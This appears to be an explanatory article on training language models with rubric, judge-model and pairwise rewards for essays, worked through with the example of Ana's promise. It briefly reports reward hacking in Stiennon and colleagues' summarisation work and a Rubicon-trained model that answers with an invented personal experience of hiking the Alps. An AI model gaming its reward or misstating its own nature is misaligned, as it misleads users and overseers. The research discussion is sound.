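# Rubric and judge-model rewards for training language models on writing that cannot be checked automatically

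## What is non-verifiable writing, and why is it hard to train on?

Non-verifiable writing, such as an essay, a piece of advice or a philosophical argument, is writing whose quality no program, answer key or experiment can determine. Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each output a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. This has worked very well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Since 2025, developers have been extending it to writing, using a second language model to assign the reward.

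One line of code can check a model's sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by comparing it with 5,050. It is harder to check an essay on whether a promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend is dead. If Ana promised him that she would never sell his piano, and five years later she needs the money, a good essay could conclude either that she has to keep it or that she may sell it, and so could a bad essay. Checking the conclusion therefore gives developers almost no information about the quality of the essay, which is what they want to improve.

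*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that success on an open-ended task is often ambiguous and has several dimensions, that many different outputs can be valid, and that one output can meet part of a request while missing another part. The right reward is not always clear in mathematics either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a program can establish that an answer is correct without establishing what to reward, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. But in mathematics those preferences are additions to a fact that can be checked, and Ana's case has no such fact.

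### How reinforcement learning on text works

The training is a loop with five steps.

1. The trainer gives a prompt to the policy, which is the usual name for the model in training.
2. The policy writes several texts for that prompt. Each text is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. They differ because the policy picks its words partly at random.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. In mathematics the scorer can be a program; for an essay it is usually a judge model, meaning a language model that scores or compares texts.
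4. The algorithm works out each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that the word choices in above-average rollouts become more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable.

The loop then repeats with new prompts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this process by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. In the simplest setup, the only reward comes after the last token, so a 1,500-word essay gets a single score. If its third paragraph is excellent and its seventh is muddled, training applies the same reward to both.

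The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematics. Most early work used an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), as Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, recounts. PPO needs an extra network that learns to predict how much reward a text will earn, and GRPO does without it by using the group as the yardstick. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

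Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

If a judge model gives four essays about Ana's piano rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps into large ones. The textbook lists this among GRPO's trade-offs. It seems to be a bigger problem for essays than for arithmetic. When a program marks answers right or wrong, a gap in reward reflects a real difference in correctness, but a gap of 0.01 between two essays may be only noise in the judge model's scores.

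If all four essays get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calls this an information bottleneck. A judge model may describe in detail what is good and bad in two essays, and may even state a preference, but if both get 0.6, the algorithm treats them the same and the judge's comments have no effect on training.

Two brakes keep the policy from changing too fast. One is clipping: within an update, once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set proportion, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it. The other is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which the literature calls the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A team at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning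 to summarize from human feedback*, wrote it straight into the reward:

R = r − β log(p / p₀)

Here r is the scorer's score, p is the probability the policy gives the text, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a text, the penalty is about 2.3β.

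The team used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into one way of writing and to keep its texts similar to those the scorer was trained on. GRPO normally has the same penalty, but in the training objective rather than the reward. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on the game of Go, keeps it there, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with software tools, drops it. The latter paper uses a rule-based checker, which does not become less accurate when the texts become strange, as a judge model might.

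### Before 2025: reward models learned from human preferences

For most of this field's short history, the scorer was a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work from 2017 in which people compared short clips of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics.

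Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. They paid people to pick the better of two summaries, collected 64,832 such comparisons, and trained the reward model to predict the choices. The model gives each summary a score, and the difference between two scores becomes a probability:

P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ maps the difference between two summaries' scores to a probability between 0 and 1 that the first is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a first score 2 points higher gives about 88%. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the preferred summary well above the rejected one. The policy is then trained using those scores as its reward.

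People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

As the team optimized policies more strongly for the score from an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries first improved, then got worse, and eventually higher scores went to summaries people liked less. (Raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming, or reward hacking.) The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

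The preferences came from paid raters. Stiennon and colleagues took great care over them, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). By contrast, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers at Anthropic found poor average agreement with their crowdworkers. Summarising a Reddit post is also an easy case. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, and warned that far more care would be needed for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, which surely include writing an essay on Ana's promise.

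By 2025 developers had several reasons to look for an alternative to reward models trained on comparisons. Wolfe gives three in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. These models need many comparisons, their standard of quality is implicit in thousands of unexplained choices, where nobody can adjust it, and they rely on surface features such as length and formatting. Meanwhile, programs that check answers had made long training runs stable in mathematics and code, and developers wanted something comparable for other tasks.

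Much of this training now uses one of three kinds of reward. With a rubric, a judge model scores a text against a list of weighted criteria. A pairwise judge reads two texts and picks the better one. A critique model describes a text's strengths and faults before giving a verdict.

All of these are easier to inspect than a preference score, but none makes an essay automatically checkable. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable yet not deterministically verifiable, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that they depend heavily on the quality of whatever applies the rubric. Pan and colleagues also explain a structural problem with reward models. A reward model is trained on a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and as training changes the policy, the policy's texts become less and less like the ones the reward model was trained on. The same problem plausibly applies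 to judge models, which are also trained on a finite amount of text.

### Conceptual questions

Not all non-verifiable writing is hard in the same way. A condolence letter has no answer key, but it does not argue for anything either. Ana's question belongs to a narrower class that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call conceptual questions. Roughly, a question is conceptual if

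- nobody has realistic access to a true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for reaching one;
- people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Conceptual questions have no agreed test for a correct answer. They include most of philosophy, such as questions about ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because there are accepted ways of finding out. Neither is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite its difficulty. It has remained unproved for more than 160 years, but mathematicians have always agreed on what would settle it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of voting rules is self-contradictory, but whether those rules capture what people mean by fairness is a conceptual question.

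The second half of the definition may make training possible. Utilitarianism, for example, is roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. If nobody knows whether it is true, a trainer cannot reward the right verdict on it. Cooper and colleagues hold that a trainer could still reward good arguments, because people agree more easily on which arguments are good than on which conclusions are right, especially when they can see what an argument is replying to.

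In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects. He might say that our intuitions about trolley cases, where one can save five people by killing one, do not depend on consequences alone, or that the theory runs into problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Both objections are sensible, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. The trolley objection is more central but will always rely on intuition, while the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous. The infinity objection would hardly matter if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases from the start.

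Cooper and colleagues admit that a theoretical justification for this is hard to give, so they point to philosophy's record instead. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. That seems right, but people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how good it is, and a reward has to be based on how good it is.

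### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

In computational research on argument, the most widely used account of what that number would measure is *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which gathers theories going back to Aristotle and sorts them under three aspects.

Logic concerns cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are worth believing, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give enough reason to draw it. Rhetoric concerns effectiveness, or how well the text persuades its intended audience. This includes credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, suitable style and good order. Dialectic concerns reasonableness, or whether the text helps resolve the disagreement in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

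An essay can do well logically, rhetorically or dialectically and badly in the other two respects. For example, an essay might argue that Ana is still bound by her promise to a friend who has died, because a promise gives its recipient a claim that only he can waive, and he no longer can. Logically, these premises may not be enough, since the claim might end when its holder dies. If the essay opens at the hospital bedside and brings the reader close to tears, it succeeds rhetorically, but the gap in the argument remains. The dialectical question is whether the essay addresses the obvious reply that a dead man is no longer there to be wronged.

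Ordinary writing that is strong in one of cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness tends to be strong in the other two. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score short posts from online debate sites from 1 to 3 on each quality. Across the 304 posts that all three annotators accepted as arguments, cogency correlated with effectiveness at 0.81 and with reasonableness at 0.78, and effectiveness correlated with reasonableness at 0.75 (1 is a perfect correlation). Some of this may be a halo effect, since the same people gave all the scores.

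In this situation, a reward can track one quality and miss another without anybody noticing. Suppose a judge model responds only to persuasiveness. Its scores on ordinary posts will look like decent scores for logic, because most persuasive posts are also cogent. Training then rewards persuasiveness directly, and the writing can become more persuasive without becoming more cogent.

The debate posts are also a poor guide to the upper end of the scale. On rebutting foreseeable objections, 231 of the 304 posts got the lowest majority score and only one got the highest. Philosophy essays depend on that skill, but a judge model can look accurate on posts like these after being tested on almost no good examples of it.

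There is little evidence on whether judge models separate the three aspects. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 older models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics, separately for each aspect, with ties allowed. The best, Llama-70B, matched the crowdworkers' choice 53.0% of the time on logic, 52.8% on rhetoric and 53.0% on dialectic. Always giving the most common answer would have scored between 46% and 48%. Current models may well do better, and these were not philosophical texts. It is a little suspicious that the three scores are so close. The model may have been equally good at three different judgments, or the model, the crowdworkers or both may have given the same general impression three times.

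## How is a rubric turned into a reward?

A single score from a judge model may reflect little more than a general impression of the essay. A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones, such as whether the essay states an objection and whether it answers that objection. The results must then be combined into one number, because GRPO can use only one reward per rollout.

The best-known recipe comes from the company Scale AI. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used it to train a small model on questions in medicine and science, and Gunjal and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It works like this:

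1. A strong language model reads a question together with a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question alone. (The average was 7.5, so the model mostly stayed near the minimum.)
2. The same model labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A pitfall is a likely mistake that the answer should avoid.
3. The policy writes 16 rollouts for the question.
4. A judge model scores each rollout using the criteria.
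5. The result becomes a reward between 0 and 1, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The Essential criteria are that the answer applies the right formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents. An Important criterion is that it explains why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first. These criteria are specific enough that a judge model with little medical knowledge can apply most of them.

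### Explicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, the judge model decides separately whether the rollout meets each criterion, and a formula does the rest. For k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 for a criterion the rollout meets and 0 for one it misses. The reward is therefore the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls get a positive weight because their wording is supposed to be positive ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the mistake earns the credit.

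Suppose a rubric for the essay on Ana's promise has four criteria:

- takes a position and gives a reason for it (5 points);
- states the strongest objection to that position (3);
- answers the objection (3);
- separates Ana's legal duty from her moral duty (1).

The policy writes four essays, which earn 11, 9, 8 and 5 of the 12 points.

| Essay | Criteria met | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
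| A | position, objection, answer | 11 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| B | position, objection, legal/moral | 9 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| C | position, objection | 8 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| D | position | 5 | 0.42 | −1.50 |

The mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Training makes essays like A much more likely and essays like D much less likely, which seems right. The results for B and C are odder. Both essays leave the objection unanswered, and they differ only in that B separates legal from moral duty. That is the least important criterion in the rubric, but it determines whether training makes such an essay more or less likely.

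The most important criterion, taking a position, has no effect on the advantages. They depend only on differences within the group, and all four essays take a position, so each gets the same 5 points. Raising the criterion's weight from 5 to 50 would leave the advantages unchanged.

The judge's verdicts are also all-or-nothing. If A's answer to the objection is barely adequate and another essay's is brilliant, both get 3 points. The formula would work just as well with partial credit, but Gunjal and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts in their experiments.

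Some rubrics subtract points for mistakes instead. In *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, a criterion can have a negative weight. The toolkit adds up the points, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If misdescribing Ana's promise costs 3 points, essay A with that mistake would get 8/12, or 0.67, the same as C. An essay that met no criteria and made the mistake would get 0 rather than −0.25, the same as an essay that met none and avoided the mistake.

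*Autorubric* also sends each criterion to the judge model in a separate request, so that a favorable judgment on one criterion is less likely to influence the others. Scoring four essays with Ana's rubric therefore takes 16 requests, or more if several judge models vote.

### Implicit aggregation

In implicit aggregation, the judge model sees the question, the rollout and the whole rubric with its labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10 without following a formula. The trainer then rescales this score to between 0 and 1.

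This way, the trainer doesn't have to choose weights, and the score can reflect judgments that a sum cannot express. For example, a judge model could give little credit for answering an objection if the essay's own position makes no sense. The disadvantage is that nobody can see how the judge arrived at a 7. The scale is also coarse, so with 16 rollouts and only ten possible scores, some rollouts have to tie.

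Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with implicit aggregation. They say fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but may be brittle, and they leave the choice to the developer.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 questions in each field, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared their method with three simpler rewards: a score from 1 to 10 with no rubric, a score from 1 to 10 for how well the rollout compared with the reference answer, and a score based on the same generic criteria for every question, such as being concise.

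They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice questions. In relative terms, implicit aggregation beat the score without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. It beat the comparison with a reference answer by much less. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because they missed what each one required.

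Part of the 31% gain on HealthBench may come from the policy learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly, since that model both assigned the rewards in training and graded the answers. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to the multiple-choice questions, where the gain was smaller.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policy trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and was tested on 1,000 others.

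| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points, and both together added 12. Rubrics written by human experts were no better than rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer. It's less clear what to use as the reference answer for an essay on Ana's promise, and a rubric based on one essay may penalise good arguments that aren't in that essay.

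The weights mattered little. The policy scored 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria. An apparently identical setup scored 35.9% in the experiment above, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model is bad at predicting the mistakes another model will make. Careless wording could be another reason. Pitfalls are supposed to describe good behaviour, but the one in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault, "Does not mention the risks". A judge model that took it literally and gave it a positive weight would reward answers for leaving out the risks.

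The training questions closest to philosophy were the 377 on medical ethics, out of 20,166 medical prompts, so none of this is evidence about philosophy.

The method is cheap enough to try on a small scale. *Autorubric* includes a training run on 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria curated by experts. The judging cost about $12. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the texts became a third shorter. But those 81 prompts were also used to choose when to stop training, which inflates the measured gain. When a different judge model graded new texts, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

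### Where rubrics come from

Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, but few projects can pay them to do so for thousands of prompts. Writing a new rubric for every prompt is costly even when a model does it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often start with one general rubric for a field and have a supervising model fill in the details for each prompt.

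A model can also write a rubric without a reference answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), it uses only the prompt to write the rubric and small programs that check any hard requirements. *QuRL* instead draws the criteria for each question from existing online material.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) derives the rubric from the writing request in three steps. A model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the text should have, merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, and describes what a text has to do to earn each range of scores. Without the merging, a quality listed twice would get double weight. For the quality of an argument, the descriptions might distinguish between evidence that is only relevant, evidence that supports the conclusion, and evidence whose connection to the conclusion the text explains. These distinctions are much closer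 to what a philosophy teacher looks for than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the essay gives a reason. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum.

Unusually, the policy receives the rubric before it writes. It was first trained to imitate texts that scored well on their rubrics, then trained further with reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, which covers fields from law to advertising, the 4-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Four human experts gave its texts an average score of 0.708, compared with 0.546 for the starting model's.

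Using the rubric as a reward explains only part of these large gains. Imitation training with the rubric visible had already raised the policy's score to 0.816, so reinforcement learning added 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182. The trained policy also received a new rubric with every test prompt.

A reward can also come from preference data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of texts in which the preferred one is already known. In its system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a rubric for the prompt, and a judge model uses the rubric to choose between the two texts. The reward is 1 if the judge chooses the preferred text and 0 otherwise.

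Training alternates between the judge and the rubric writer, starting with the judge, and each model stays fixed while the other trains. When Xu and colleagues started with the rubric writer instead, average accuracy on tests for judge models fell from 74.8% to 72.4%. They attribute the drop to the rubric writer learning little from a judge that is still unreliable.

In one nearly conceptual test question, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent and says they care about both physical and psychological violence. One answer discusses the horrors of war, and the other describes thumb wars as a harmless pastime. A rival judge model preferred the answer about real war. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge correctly chose the one that did. But this tests whether an answer stays on the subject, and a judge could pass without being able to tell a good account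 of violence from a bad one.

Rubric-ARM's results on writing are modest. On WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts in several genres, it agreed with the recorded preferences 63.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training a policy on data from Rubric-ARM raised the policy's score on a creative-writing test from 37.4 to 39.3, compared with 38.8 for *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Rubric-ARM uses the rubric to guide a pairwise judge rather than to award points directly. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each rollout with a baseline text that the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares them twice, once in each order, and each win adds 0.5 to the rollout's reward. The rubric can be no better than the preferences behind it. If people preferred the more eloquent essay, a rubric that favours eloquence will look accurate.

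### Rubicon

The study closest to humanities writing is *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained Rubicon-preview, a model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with more than 10,000 rubrics and only about 5,000 training examples. People wrote some of the rubrics, language models wrote others, and some were written by both together.

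Each rubric has several dimensions, and each dimension has a weight and a ladder of score levels. The starting point is a weighted sum, but Huang and colleagues modify it in several ways:

- A veto sets the whole reward to zero if the text fails a critical test. They used one against texts that open by praising the user's question or that praise themselves.
- Saturation gives less and less extra credit for a dimension on which the text is already good, so the policy can't make up for everything else by excelling at one thing.
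- Interaction terms let the value of one dimension depend on another.
- Stretching widens the gaps between high scores, where good texts would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

In Ana's case, an interaction term could give credit for answering the objection only if the essay had stated it fairly.

Huang and colleagues trained the model in two stages because of what they call a seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered its scores by about 6 points on each of two tests of following precise instructions. Training only on instructions lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They therefore trained on instructions first and on open-ended writing afterwards, which they described as a practical fix and not a definitive solution.

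| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging creative writing) | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie (following instructions) | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| IFScale (following instructions) | 54.68 | 60.79 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 |

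The average was higher than the 68.08 of DeepSeek-V3, which has over 20 times as many parameters. More than a third of the gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades stories rather than writes them. Without Judgemark, the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. In an outside test included in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the same model also improved on several open-ended tasks and got worse at following instructions.

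None of these tests, which Huang and colleagues call humanities-centric, measures whether an argument is good. The rubric for creativity and empathy wouldn't measure it well either. Its three criteria are emotional connection with the user, intellectual contribution, and composition. Composition covers logical coherence, linguistic sophistication and "overall rhetorical artistry", and the rubric describes substance and style as inseparable. Composition is the only criterion that mentions logic, and an essay with beautiful sentences and a gap in its argument could score well on it.

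One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests that a text can also depart from its rubric. The rubric required a plain narrative style with short, simple sentences and no artificiality. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it was an AI and had no such experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as a success in sounding more human. The answer does sound less like a chatbot, but it is untrue and its style is not plain.

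### What a weighted sum loses

Two different essays can earn the same total. Suppose essay E takes a position on Ana's promise and separates legal from moral duty, but ignores objections. Essay F states the strongest objection to keeping the promise and answers it well, but never takes a position. E gets 5 + 1 points and F gets 3 + 3, so both get a reward of 0.5 and training treats them the same.

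In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) propose a different way of combining the verdicts, called Rubric Response Theory. They argue that a criterion's points express how much it should count, not how informative its verdict is about the quality of the text. In their experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group, as the criterion about taking a position did for essays A to D.

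Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this version, each text has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that a text meets the criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A text whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty therefore has an even chance of meeting it. The discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. If bad essays meet a criterion nearly as often as good ones do, its discrimination is low.

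The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together. More exactly, it is the z that maximises

(sum of log P over criteria met) + (sum of log(1 − P) over criteria missed) − z²/(2σ²)

The last term represents a starting assumption that most texts are near the average quality of zero, and σ sets how strong that assumption is.

Here are some made-up values for Ana's rubric. Almost every essay takes a position, but answering the objection is hard and separates good essays from bad ones.

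| Criterion | Points | Difficulty b | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a position with a reason | 5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| States the strongest objection | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers it | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Separates legal from moral duty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With σ = 1, essay E gets a quality of −0.31 and essay F gets 0.46, so F is now clearly ahead instead of tied with E.

A small network predicts these values from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and updates them using the judge's verdicts as training changes the policy. The values also show which criteria are worth checking. Yazdani and colleagues skipped half of the criteria and still came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric. Checking fewer criteria matters because judging was the slowest part of each training step they measured.

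The effect on the trained models was small. On four sets of rubrics, including ones for medicine and science, a 4-billion-parameter policy met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so it's hard to say whether the method improves the policy or mainly saves money.

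For philosophy, the bigger problem is the assumption that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one shared quality. When Yazdani and colleagues tested this on their own data, the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. That may be good enough for medical answers. But an essay can be cogent without being persuasive, or the reverse, and then there is no single quality to estimate.

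The method also has no outside standard for discrimination, because it gives a criterion a high value when texts that meet it tend to do well on the rest of the rubric. If most of the rubric favours clear and orderly prose, and the one essay with an original argument is unclear and disorganized, the method will tend to rate the originality criterion as a poor indicator of quality.

Another option is to group a rubric's criteria by the capability they test. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) does this, gives extra help to capabilities that lag behind, and tries to preserve the gains in each one during training. On scientific questions, this method scored up to 7.6 points higher than reinforcement learning that ignored the rubric's structure. A similar method might stop good style from masking weak logic in an essay's score, provided the judge model could tell the two apart.

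## How do pairwise judges and critique models produce a reward?

Comparing two texts is often easier for a judge model than scoring one alone. It might give two competent essays about Ana's promise 7 out of 10 each because it has no clear standard for separating a 7 from an 8. With the essays side by side, it may detect that one answers the objection that nobody can wrong a dead man, while the other only mentions it. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores for single texts vary a lot and separate similar texts poorly, and that comparisons pick up smaller differences.

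Comparison also suits GRPO, which doesn't need scores on an absolute scale to compute advantages. But pairwise preferences, like single scores, make it hard to tell which quality of the writing has improved. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training a small model to write stories, therefore has the judge model score 18 qualities separately and give evidence from the text.

### From comparisons to scores

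The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a positive strength s, so that

P(a beats b) = sₐ / (sₐ + s_b)

If r is the natural logarithm of s, this equals σ(rₐ − r_b), the formula Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. A trainer can also fit the strengths directly to a judge's verdicts on one group of rollouts, without a reward model.

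Suppose a judge model compares each pair of three essays 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 10/15, and 4/(4 + 1) equals 12/15. GRPO turns the logarithms of these strengths (1.39, 0.69 and 0) into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Counting wins would have given the same ranking here (22, 15 and 8 wins out of 30), as it always does when every pair of essays is compared equally often. The Bradley–Terry model is more useful when essays have been compared with different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating a strong essay than a weak one.

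The model has no room for ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended it with a number θ, which is at least 1 and sets how readily the judge calls a tie:

P(a beats b) = sₐ / (sₐ + θs_b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)sₐs_b / ((sₐ + θs_b)(s_b + θsₐ))

With θ = 1, ties never happen and the first formula is Bradley–Terry again. With θ = 1.5, essay A beats B 57% of the time, B beats A 25% of the time, and they tie 18% of the time. Two equally strong essays tie 20% of the time. Allowing ties seems sensible for essays, because a judge that has to choose between two equally good ones chooses at random, which only adds noise to the advantages.

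Both models assume that a single scale explains all the verdicts. But a judge might prefer A to B because A is more rigorous, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more original. If it makes these same choices every time, the best fit gives all three essays the same strength, so their advantages are zero even though the judge had a consistent preference in every pair.

### What comparisons cost

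A full tournament compares every pair of rollouts, so n rollouts require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Judge models tend to favour a text because of its position, so careful trainers have each pair judged in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Comparing one rollout with each of the others takes fewer judgments.

| Rollouts | Pairs in a full tournament | Judgments in both orders | Pairs with one shared opponent |
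|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 15 |

Comparing each rollout with one shared opponent takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. But if one of 8 rollouts is the shared opponent, the judge never compares the other seven with each other, so its judgments show only which of them beat that opponent.

### Writing-Zero: an opponent from the same group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the shared-opponent design to train models at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese texts. Their pairwise judge is also a critique model. It reads a request and two texts, then writes principles for judging responses to that request. It criticises both texts against those principles and gives each a score from 0 to 10, and the text with the higher score wins.

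They trained the judge in three steps:

1. They started with about 30,000 pairs of texts with known preferences, and kept the roughly 10,000 that an existing reward model scored highly and separated clearly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles and critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, in both orders. It favoured the first text about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues kept the 500 pairs on which it was right both ways round, and trained their judge to imitate those critiques.
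3. They trained the judge further with GRPO. A correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but a correct verdict with a gap of less than 2 points between the scores earned proportionally less.

The first step favoured pairs that the old reward model already ranked the same way as the recorded preference, so the new judge probably shares some of the old model's preferences.

The policy then trains with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one rollout at random as a temporary reference. Every rollout judged better than the reference gets a reward of 1, and every other rollout gets −1. The algorithm uses these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

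The four essays on Ana's promise run from A, the best, to D, the worst. If the judge ranks them correctly and B is the opponent, A gets 1, while C and D get −1. If D is the opponent, C gets 1. C's reward therefore depends on which opponent is drawn, but the average rewards over each essay's three possible opponents follow the ranking, at 1 for A, 1/3 for B, −1/3 for C and −1 for D.

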